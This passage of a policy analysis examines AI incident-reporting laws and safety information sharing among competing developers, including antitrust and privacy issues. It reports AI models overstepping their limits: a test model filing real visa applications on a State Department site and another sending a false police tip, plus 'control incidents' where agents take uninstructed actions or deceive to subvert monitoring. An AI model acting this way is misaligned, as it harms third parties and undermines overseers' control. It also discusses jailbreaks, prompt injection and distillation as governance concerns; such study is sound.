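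Their severity scores also show how much the outcome depends on the assessor. They report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified for escalation because, as groups, they met the severity criterion, which requires Level 4 on a five-level scale. But neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding these up, so another team could have applied the same criteria and stopped at an alert.

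More usefully, Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that they think cause laws to miss incidents: triggers that require confirmed harm, assessment of each incident on its own, thresholds that nobody can test in practice, and rules written for single events when the harm is continuous.

### Actual or potential harm

A reporting rule triggered only by harm works badly when the developer can see the danger but not its consequences. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft within hours, but any harm would happen later and on someone else's computers. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, which the developer may never learn about.

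Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to notify it of even a single case of smallpox.

SB 53 has one reporting trigger that needs no confirmed harm, and it is narrow. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same wording in New York's amended law. The developer first judges whether each condition is met, so the authority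 may never learn of a case if the developer decides that the added risk was not material.

New York had considered a wider list. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, as summarised in the National Law Review, included the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the earlier version tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final law uses the same definition as California, so developers do not have to assess one event in two ways, but it no longer explicitly mentions failed controls.

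Accounts of California's definition also differ. Gomez and colleagues, citing section 1107, describe a version that covers theft of weights leading to property damage. BillTrack50's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that section 1107 is in the Labor Code, while the chapter on developers' transparency is in the Business and Professions Code. The definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote for reporting mentions only death or bodily injury. A developer that looked up the wrong chapter could misjudge whether it had to report a theft.

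### Severity

The EU Act requires providers to report "serious" harm to health but gives no measure for deciding when harm is serious. The trigger for breaches of fundamental-rights law is even harder to apply. As Gomez and colleagues point out, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what breaches each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data.

SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its definition of catastrophic risk is easy to apply but leaves out a great deal. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would meet neither threshold. However, these thresholds don't apply to loss of control of a frontier model, where one resulting injury would be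 enough.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT failures at financial firms, is in between. Gomez and colleagues list its thresholds as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states affected, and a financial impact above €100,000. The 10% threshold, if applied to AI, would catch failures that matter to a small service. A breach affecting 10,000 people would exceed it in an application with 80,000 users, but would affect only 0.2% of users in a service with five million.

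These numbers are better suited to a payment system that stops working than to an assistant that keeps working but gives bad advice. An AI law could also combine several measurable thresholds, but it would need others, such as the number of wrong decisions that people cannot reverse.

### Single events and accumulated harm

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one such image might score Level 2 or 3 on their scale, while the whole set would reach Level 4 or 5. If a law considered each image separately, regulators would receive either no reports or, at the peak rate, more than 160,000 a day, depending on whether a single image met the reporting threshold. It makes more sense to treat the images as one incident with one cause. DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause, but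 SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining several.

Grouping cases by cause works only if someone can see enough of them. Data sharing between developers would reveal a fault that appears in several companies' products, but other patterns leave few traces in any developer's logs. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors identified the Russian campaigns in the test. A reporting scheme that accepted evidence only from developers would have missed them.

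Some harms never become events. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call such cases standing conditions because they have no clear beginning or end. A rule that requires a report whenever they are present would always be triggered, but without one the authority would not learn of them.

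They propose tolerance-based monitoring instead, which is how banks treat fraud. A bank expects some losses, sets a limit, and escalates when losses exceed it. For a chatbot, the limit should apply to the percentage of users affected as well as the number. OpenAI's figures imply about 700 million weekly users. If that number grew by a fifth while the rate stayed at 0.07%, the affected group would grow to about 600,000 even though the product was no more harmful to each user. A rise in the rate to 0.09% would suggest a change in the model or in the people using it.

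Before regulators could set such limits, developers would have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users with risk factors, while Anthropic has counted conversations with "disempowerment potential". Anthropic found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 of the conversations it studied, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both companies published these figures as one-off research. Without agreed categories and continuous measurement, each developer chooses its own baseline, and a developer that chooses a high one will seem to have little to report.

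### Internal use and the October 2026 guidance

Developers often see troubling behaviour before they release a product. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model in testing was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form, but it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Reporting rules triggered by harm to the public fit this case poorly, because nobody was injured and no product was on sale.

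Article 73 applies to systems on the EU market. New York's law also covers incidents before a model's release. Its report form must ask whether an incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But an internal event must still meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and most events during testing cause no death or injury.

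On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

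National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the two definitions. In an SI control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. An SI control near miss stops short of an incident but involves a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

These definitions depend on whether an agent crossed a boundary, while Article 73's depends on whether anyone was harmed. As Hoefer argues, the visa applications appear to fit the federal definition of an incident, but under Article 73 they would be a near miss at most. Two companies could therefore agree to report "all near misses" and expect very different reports. Their agreement should specify whether a near miss means an event without harm or one in which the agent stayed within its limits.

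An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an agent reads, therefore falls outside the definition. A security executive criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He adds that the guidance is addressed to developers and deployers but not to the outside organisations that agents break into. His company sells security services, but he points out a practical difficulty with the exclusion, since an investigator may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. A report should therefore start with the boundary the agent crossed and leave the cause until later.

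Under the guidance, organisations should first meet their legal reporting duties and then share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. They should also preserve the model weights, logs and rejected actions needed for an investigation. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, predicts that courts and insurers will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would give them some force without a statute.

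Federal policy may become stricter. In the same month, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and appointed an official to design the process. NIST is also planning broader work and may split its general guidance on incident response into one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The second part could apply to ordinary failures, such as wrong insurance decisions, in which no agent escapes its limits.

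### Deadlines

A deadline is hard to enforce unless the law makes clear when it starts to run. Accounts of New York's 72-hour rule disagree on this. CIO Dive reports that the period starts when the developer learns that an incident occurred. Berman and Oberfield (2025), writing before the final amendment in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say it starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. The two moments could be weeks apart if a team needs time to find out whether an event qualifies. A developer should count from the earlier one until its lawyers have checked the final text.

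Neither starting point penalises slow detection. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to the TechRadar article, 72 days passed before Anthropic noticed, and Hoefer reports that the police were told in early October. A reporting period that starts on discovery would have begun in late September. The European Commission's draft template partly addresses this by including the dates on which an incident started, ended and was detected, although Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not define these dates precisely. An authority that receives them can at least see which developers are slow to find their own incidents.

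The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if developers are expected to have found the root cause by then. Reporting in stages avoids this problem. New York's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, and developers may amend a report later. Signatories of the EU code send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

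The length of the first deadline should depend on what the recipient can do with the news. Police or a hospital may be able to prevent an injury if they hear about the event within 24 hours. An authority that collects reports to find recurring faults gains little from hearing that quickly, and would learn more from a report written after two weeks of investigation.

### The dispute over near misses

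GovAI argues that current regimes do not reliably bring serious failures to light. California's threshold missed the Hugging Face breach, and the public learned about other incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators. Its brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
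3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to establish which agent acted.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect a firm from specified penalties if it reports early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

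The Frontier Model Forum favours voluntary channels partly because of its concern about candour. It also argues that broad reporting duties would bury important signals among trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead firms to report inconsistently.

Whether the volume of reports would be a serious problem depends on who has to report. According to the TechRadar article, four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and its author counted over 80 documented cases. Even if all 80 had occurred in those four months, an authority would have received about 20 a month. Near misses would be more numerous, but if there were 2,000 a year and each took two hours to read and sort, two or three full-time staff could handle them. A duty on every business that uses AI could produce 200,000 reports a year and require more than 200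 staff. The Forum's objection is therefore much stronger against a general duty than against one for frontier developers.

Inconsistent reporting is a problem even when few companies report. Under the federal definition, a near miss has to present a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and two safety teams could easily disagree about which risks qualify. A company that looks carefully and reports everything would also appear more dangerous than one with poor monitoring. An authority should therefore not use near-miss counts to rank companies. The reports would still help show how safeguards fail. Three developers that describe the same gap in a test environment can learn from each other's reports, even if their counts are not comparable.

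The argument about candour is the hardest to answer. A full report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. If the law did no more than require a report, lawyers would probably cut it to the minimum, but under a voluntary scheme the company could say nothing at all. The law can compel a company to disclose that an event took place, but getting a frank explanation requires protection or trust.

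GovAI's evidence shows that serious events fell outside existing rules. Companies voluntarily disclosed some of these, and the evidence does not show whether a duty to report would have revealed the others sooner. A duty to report near misses is also hard to enforce, since there is usually no victim to complain and only the developer may know what happened. This difficulty makes the recommendation on preserving data more important. If developers had to keep logs of rejected actions and agents' attempts to leave a test environment, an inspector could compare a sample of those logs with the reports the authority had received.

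Other industries show that people can be frank even when investigations are compulsory. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules that require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. They also argue that AI developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them, which favours a legal duty to report. Aviation is an imperfect model, though, because investigators can measure whether two aircraft flew too close together, while developers do not yet agree on what counts as a near miss by an AI agent.

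### What a tiered scheme would gain and cost

A law could combine a duty to report with deadlines and protections that vary by event, as in the scheme below. The intervals are illustrative.

| Event | What the developer sends | When | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm or imminent danger | A short factual notice, followed by updates and an independent investigation | 24 to 72 hours | None beyond existing law |
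| An event on a short list of boundary violations, such as theft of weights or an agent entering an outside system without permission | A factual account, with logs preserved | 15 days | No penalty for the event itself if the report is prompt and complete |
| A near miss in which safeguards narrowly prevented such an event | A structured summary of what failed and what stopped it | Every three months | The same, and no publication of company names |
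| Continuous harm across many users | Rates in agreed categories | Every three months, or at once if a rate exceeds its limit | No penalty for an accurate rate |

Firms would continue to share routine anomalies and early research findings with each other voluntarily. The second tier would cover the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of injury. Developers would also not have to decide whether catastrophic risk had "materially" increased, because the list would name events that their engineers can observe.

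The scheme's main advantage over a purely voluntary system is that failing to report would become a violation. Compared with a single broad duty to report, it would let staff respond to urgent notices first and study near misses in batches. Quarterly summaries would also give engineers time to explain a failure properly, which addresses the Forum's concern about hasty reports.

Developers would be tempted to classify incidents as near misses because near misses would be treated more leniently. To discourage this, the authority would need the power to move a report to a higher tier, and developers that deliberately mislabelled events would have to lose their protection. Lawyers could then argue over each borderline case, particularly over whether an agent had entered an outside system or only tried to.

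A safe harbour that stops a report from ever being used against the company that wrote it might also make it harder for someone harmed by the same fault to prove a claim. The law could limit this by protecting the report while leaving the underlying logs available to courts. Companies would then be slightly less protected when they report, so some would disclose less.

Independent investigation would require the most resources. Investigators would need access to models, logs and staff, and a developer might have to keep a training run paused while they worked. Investigating every near miss would occupy the few specialists needed for serious incidents. An authority could instead investigate a near miss only if it recurred at several developers or if a single remaining safeguard had prevented severe harm. It would still have to read the quarterly summaries closely enough to notice such cases.

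## Sharing safety information between competing firms

Much of what a developer's safety team learns falls outside any duty to report, including new ways to trick a model and most near misses. Other developers, usually competitors, learn of it only if the firm chooses to share it.

### Why a firm withholds

Suppose five developers sell similar models, and one of them finds a way to make its own model ignore its safety rules. Sharing a report on the discovery would give each of the five firms a benefit of 1 unit. The other four could fix the same weakness, and the firm that shared the report would benefit because an accident at any of them could bring stricter rules for the whole industry. But sharing would also have a downside of 3 units for that firm, from staff time, legal risk and lost competitive advantage.

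The five firms together would gain 5 from a shared report, more than the 3 that the firm that wrote it would lose by sharing. But that firm would gain only 1, for a net loss of 2, so it keeps the report to itself. The other firms reason the same way about their own discoveries. If all five shared one report each, every firm would gain 5 and lose 3, leaving each better off by 2. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes competition on safety as a collective action problem of this type.

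A safe harbour would lead the author to share if it cut the cost of sharing from 3 to below 1, which is the author's own benefit from sharing. At a cost of 0.8, the author gains 0.2 even if no other firm shares. However, a safe harbour can remove only legal costs, so legal risk would have to account for more than 2 of the 3. If half the cost came from helping competitors, the author would still face a cost of at least 1.5 and would withhold.

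Reciprocity can work without changing the law. Suppose each firm makes one discovery per quarter, and the others permanently exclude any firm they catch withholding. A firm that always shares earns 2 per quarter. A firm that withholds earns 4 in the first quarter, because it receives four reports and avoids the loss from sharing its own, but earns nothing after the others exclude it. If a firm values next quarter's earnings at a fraction *d* of this quarter's, sharing is worth 2/(1 − *d*) and withholding is worth 4. Sharing is therefore better if *d* is more than one half, which should be true of any firm that expects to stay in the market for years.

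This result assumes that the other firms always notice withholding. In practice, a firm that hides a discovery looks the same as a firm that found nothing. If the others detect withholding with probability *p* each quarter, *d* has to exceed 1/(1 + *p*). The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when *p* is 0.25, and to about 0.95 when *p* is 0.05. A firm that fears losing its market position within a year may not be that patient.

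Reciprocity also works poorly between unequal firms. If one developer makes three discoveries per quarter and the others make one each, the leader gains 7 from the others' reports but loses 9 by sharing its own. It would prefer no exchange, although each of the others would gain 4 overall. An exchange that depends on the best-informed firm therefore has to reduce what that firm loses by sharing or offer it something besides other firms' reports.

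### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main information-sharing arrangement between leading developers is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation in which the firms' experts and lawyers defined its scope and legal protections. During that year, the Forum also tried simpler exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

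The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from;
- threats, such as the identity of a likely attacker or the technical traces of an attempt to break in;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

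A recipient can use the information only for specified purposes. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and safety research. A firm may, for instance, train its model on artificial examples to close a known safety gap, but it may not use a competitor's report to make its product more attractive in other ways. This restriction is easier to follow for reports about jailbreaks than for reports about dangerous capabilities, because a report that a competitor's unreleased model is unusually good at hacking also reveals something about the competitor's next product. Members can reduce this problem by sending such reports to a small safety team that takes no part in product planning.

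In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try out sharing with developers outside the Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written a few months later, notes that the Forum's members did not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies.

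Outsiders can't check how well the exchange works. The Forum's public accounts don't include the full agreement or a count of exchanges, and Felstead said in 2025 that very few details of the mechanism were public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the six firms exchange reports every week or twice a year, or whether one firm supplies most of them. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, the number of members that contributed, and the typical delay between discovery and sharing. These figures would not reveal any vulnerability, and they would help members too, since a firm is more likely to keep contributing if it knows that others do.

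### The exchange on distillation

There is somewhat more evidence about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities at lower cost. Many firms do this with their own models, but it becomes adversarial when someone copies a competitor's model without permission. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three firms were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

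Joint monitoring is well suited to detecting model copying because a copier can spread its requests across several companies. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, considers it useful to share data such as account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour, according to Just Security. Yet sharing remained limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that because of antitrust law, members had been cautious in discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

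The firms have unusually strong incentives to share in this case. A company that reports a distillation attempt is saying that a competitor of every member attacked it, so it has little to be embarrassed about. It also has money at stake. US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The exchange shows that rivals can cooperate against a common threat, but it is weak evidence that they would tell each other about their own failures.

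### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would be open to far more organisations. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed it on 4 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the draft principles, under which organisations would report security incidents and near misses confidentially, notify anyone affected, and analyse the causes together. Their reviews would cover the model and everything around it, including software tools, monitoring and human operators. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to use.

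The software vendor in the insurance example could benefit from such a scheme, whereas the Forum's agreement covers only its members. But SAFE focuses on security incidents, so it might not accept a report about wrongly refused claims.

The SAFE draft calls for "timely" notification but sets no deadline. In August, SAFE was still a proposal, and its backers had publicly asked for contributions to the guidelines. Companies that want to rely on SAFE in a contract should therefore set their own deadline and name another channel in case the exchange does not start.

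The size of the group would also change the incentives. In a group of six, the others may notice that one member never contributes, but this is much harder among 120. SAFE would therefore have to depend less on reciprocity and more on making reports easy and safe to submit. The draft provides for confidentiality and a focus on learning instead of blame, but it leaves existing legal duties in place and cannot protect a company from a lawsuit.

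### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the per se rule to agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, which means they condemn the agreement without considering any claimed benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

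Felstead distinguishes sharing safety information from agreeing to limit output. He thinks that sharing incident reports or testing each other's models is unlikely to raise serious concerns. A joint decision to delay a model is much riskier because it restricts what the firms sell. The same discovery can lead to either. If developer A finds a jailbreak that also works on developer B's unreleased model, A could share the finding with B, or the two could agree to delay the model.

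| What happens next | Probable position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| A tells B how the jailbreak works | Rule of reason, with little risk if the exchange is limited to the vulnerability |
| B decides alone to delay its model | No agreement, so Section 1 does not apply |
| A and B tell each other their planned release dates | Risky, because the dates could help them coordinate even without a formal agreement |
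| A and B agree that neither will release a model until both have fixed the fault | Considerable risk that a court will apply the per se rule |
| A law requires both firms to wait | No violation |

A firm can act on a competitor's warning as long as it makes the decision alone. The parties to an exchange should write this requirement into their rules, keep a record of who decided what, and ban discussion of prices, customers, release dates and training budgets.

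Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more formal arrangement in 2023, in which developers would pause work when any of them found dangerous capabilities in a model. Felstead considers a version in which each firm makes a separate agreement with the same independent auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. Objective tests and an outside auditor would strengthen the argument for judging the arrangement under the rule of reason, but the other firms would still reduce their output when one firm's model failed a test.

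Legal uncertainty can hinder even lawful exchanges. According to Just Security, the law is not clear enough for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms directly. Each exchange may need a slow legal review, and busy researchers skip the exchange rather than ask for one. A template approved in advance would help with the simplest cases. For example, it could let a researcher send any member a description of a jailbreak and the models it affects without further approval, but require a lawyer to review anything about an unreleased product.

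The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research ventures some antitrust protection. It applies the rule of reason to them and, if the parties notify the authorities, limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Its protection also depends on a contract, which fast-moving research often lacks, according to the Just Security article. A standing agreement between firms might solve this for exchanges they can anticipate.

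Firms can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter on how it would probably respond to a planned collaboration. The reply often takes months, which may be acceptable for a permanent exchange but not for a warning about an attack in progress.

### Exemption or guidance

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared this collaboration to airlines helping each other on safety.

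Amodei and Lehane could both be right under Felstead's analysis, because they were discussing different activities. Amodei's essay proposed slowing the development of the most capable models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that agreements to do this raise significant antitrust issues, since courts could treat them as limits on output or innovation. The talks Lehane described appear to be about safety cooperation without a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

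Competition officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading firms from challengers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argued that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited developers to bring specific concerns to the department.

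#### The bill in Congress

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, with companion sponsors in the House. Its exemption would let firms exchange information or assistance about listed AI security risks. Firms could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release because of such a risk, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They would not need its approval, but the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them.

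An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta offered as an amendment in the House, was more cautious. It protected exchanges of information for coordinating strategies such as delay, whereas the July bill protects the agreements themselves (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

The listed risks include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over an AI system. Invented citations and biased recruitment tools are not on the list, so firms that shared information about those would still be subject to ordinary antitrust law.

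A firm that used the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost exclusively for security. This could be difficult in distillation cases, where a developer has an obvious interest in protecting its revenue. The exemption for information sharing also does not permit boycotts. Firms could probably use it to tell each other about suspicious accounts, but a joint decision to refuse service to a suspected copier would be harder to defend unless they used the bill's procedure for coordinated limits.

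Reports differ on the bill's progress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote in September that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Asianet Newsable, citing a Bloomberg report with one unnamed source, said that bill already included the proposal. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that on 1 December lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the final defence bill. Firms therefore could not yet rely on the exemption. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

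#### Guidance from the competition authorities

The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024. Under the guidelines, the agencies presumed that some collaborations were lawful, such as those whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. This presumption would not have helped the largest AI developers much, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would assess other collaborations.

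According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter, the two authorities accepted comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly also considering guidance on AI safety. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked its contributors whether existing law was sufficient or firms needed clearer guidance.

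In 2014, when companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks, US antitrust authorities issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of technical threat information. Congress added a statutory exemption 20 months later. A similar statement could cover jailbreaks and attack patterns, but it would not settle whether firms may agree to delay a release.

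Guidance also binds only the authorities that issue it. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. A US exemption would stop such claims if the firms could prove they met its conditions, but it would not protect them from competition authorities in other countries.

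It is hard to know how much sharing an exemption would produce. The Just Security article calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, but it was written by people who helped develop the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. It also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. Firms also have a reason to blame antitrust law, since this is less embarrassing than admitting that they do not want to help a competitor. If Congress passes the exemption, comparing the number of exchanges before and after would provide better evidence than any of these statements.

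### The risk of entrenching leading firms

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objects that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead. He argued that these firms would be able to set the rules and standards for the rest of the market, Infocom reports. AI Central similarly argues that in joint testing, a company that helps choose the safety threshold for a type of model can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes.

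This objection applies most strongly to agreements on thresholds and release conditions. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak does not prevent anyone from selling a model. But a members-only exchange can put outsiders at a disadvantage. If six large developers fix a weakness that a smaller one has never heard of, the smaller firm's model will be easier to attack and will look less safe to customers. Attackers may also move to the unprotected model, so the public remains at risk.

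Gomez runs a company that competes with the firms he criticises, but his argument does not depend on his motives. Defenders of the bill point out that its protection would also cover small developers. The protection would make it lawful to include them but would not require anyone to do so.

An exchange could reduce the problem by requiring members to notify any developer whose model is affected, whether or not it belongs to the group, and to publish the criteria for joining. A body that no single company controls should decide disputes about access, as the SAFE draft proposes for its own findings. The exchange should leave release conditions to regulators or a separate standards organisation. Existing members might resist these rules, partly because they would remove some of the benefit of belonging.

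### Liability and discovery in court

No general rule forbids a company from telling others about its failures, but doing so creates evidence. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. If a company sends a report to five competitors, six companies have copies, and someone harmed by the failure it describes might obtain it from any of them.

Receiving a warning also carries legal risk. If a developer receives a warning, does nothing, and a user is later harmed by the same weakness, the warning helps to show that the developer knew. Some lawyers might therefore prefer that their company received no warnings. An exchange can counter this by requiring members to acknowledge each warning and record how they assessed it, because a documented decision that the weakness did not affect a company's model is easier to defend than a failure to read the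 warning.

The Senate bill covers antitrust claims and keeps notices to the Justice Department out of public records requests, but it does not solve this problem because it does not address claims by injured people or discovery. A legislature could extend a safe harbour for reports to an authority so that it also covers reports shared between firms. Without such a law, firms can limit their exposure by keeping the report factual. They should also leave out their lawyers' analysis, because sharing it with outsiders can end its legal privilege, the right to keep it confidential in court.

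### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that explains to a competitor how its safety filter works, without restricting how the information is used, may lose that protection. Developers usually guard against this with a confidentiality agreement that lists permitted uses, like the one the Forum's members signed. They can also share less, since a competitor needs the prompt that defeated the filter and the type of answer it produced, but usually not the filter's design.

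Joint testing exposes more of a firm's information to its competitors. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, which limited what each could learn about the other's plans. Felstead regards the restriction to public models as a possible shortcoming, because developers can still fix problems in unreleased models before anyone uses them.

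Contracts with customers can forbid a developer from sharing safety information even when it is willing to. The developer may have promised a business customer that nobody outside the service will see the customer's prompts or learn about its use of the product. Deloitte's MyAssist operated under this kind of confidentiality. If the developer discovers a fault through such a customer's logs, it may need the customer's permission to share anything that could identify the customer.

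New contracts can avoid this difficulty with a clause that allows the developer to share safety findings after removing the customer's name, data and business details. For existing contracts, the developer can try to reproduce the fault with an invented example. If the fault recurs, the developer can usually share that example without disclosing anything the customer provided. Some faults appear only with the customer's own documents, and the developer has to ask the customer for permission to share those.

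### User privacy

Reports about misuse often contain information about users, such as account details and network addresses. This information can help several firms recognise the same attacker, but it can also identify an innocent customer. Under EU data protection law, a network address can count as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for passing it on. The Senate bill would not change this, because its exemption covers only antitrust law.

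The simplest remedy is to describe the method without identifying the person who used it. Other developers rarely need to know who wrote a jailbreak. Distillation is harder because the firms are trying to find out whether the same party is using accounts on different services to copy their models.

Firms could share hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and two firms that compute it in the same way can find identical prompts without showing each other the words. But changing a single character produces a different code, so a careful attacker can avoid a match. Hashing also gives little protection to information that is easy to guess. Someone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and see which of them appear. Cryptographic methods for matching records can reduce this risk. An exchange should still set a date for deleting user data and give people a way to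 challenge a false match, since a shared warning could lead several companies to block the same innocent person.

### Information too hazardous to circulate

Some findings are dangerous to share even when the law allows it. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon from several models is as useful to an attacker as it is to the people who can fix those models. The Forum plans to develop safety tools that it considers too sensitive to publish and to distribute them through restricted channels.

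The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and 70% with 120. A broad exchange such as SAFE would therefore be a poor place to share a working attack of this kind, even if all its members were trustworthy.

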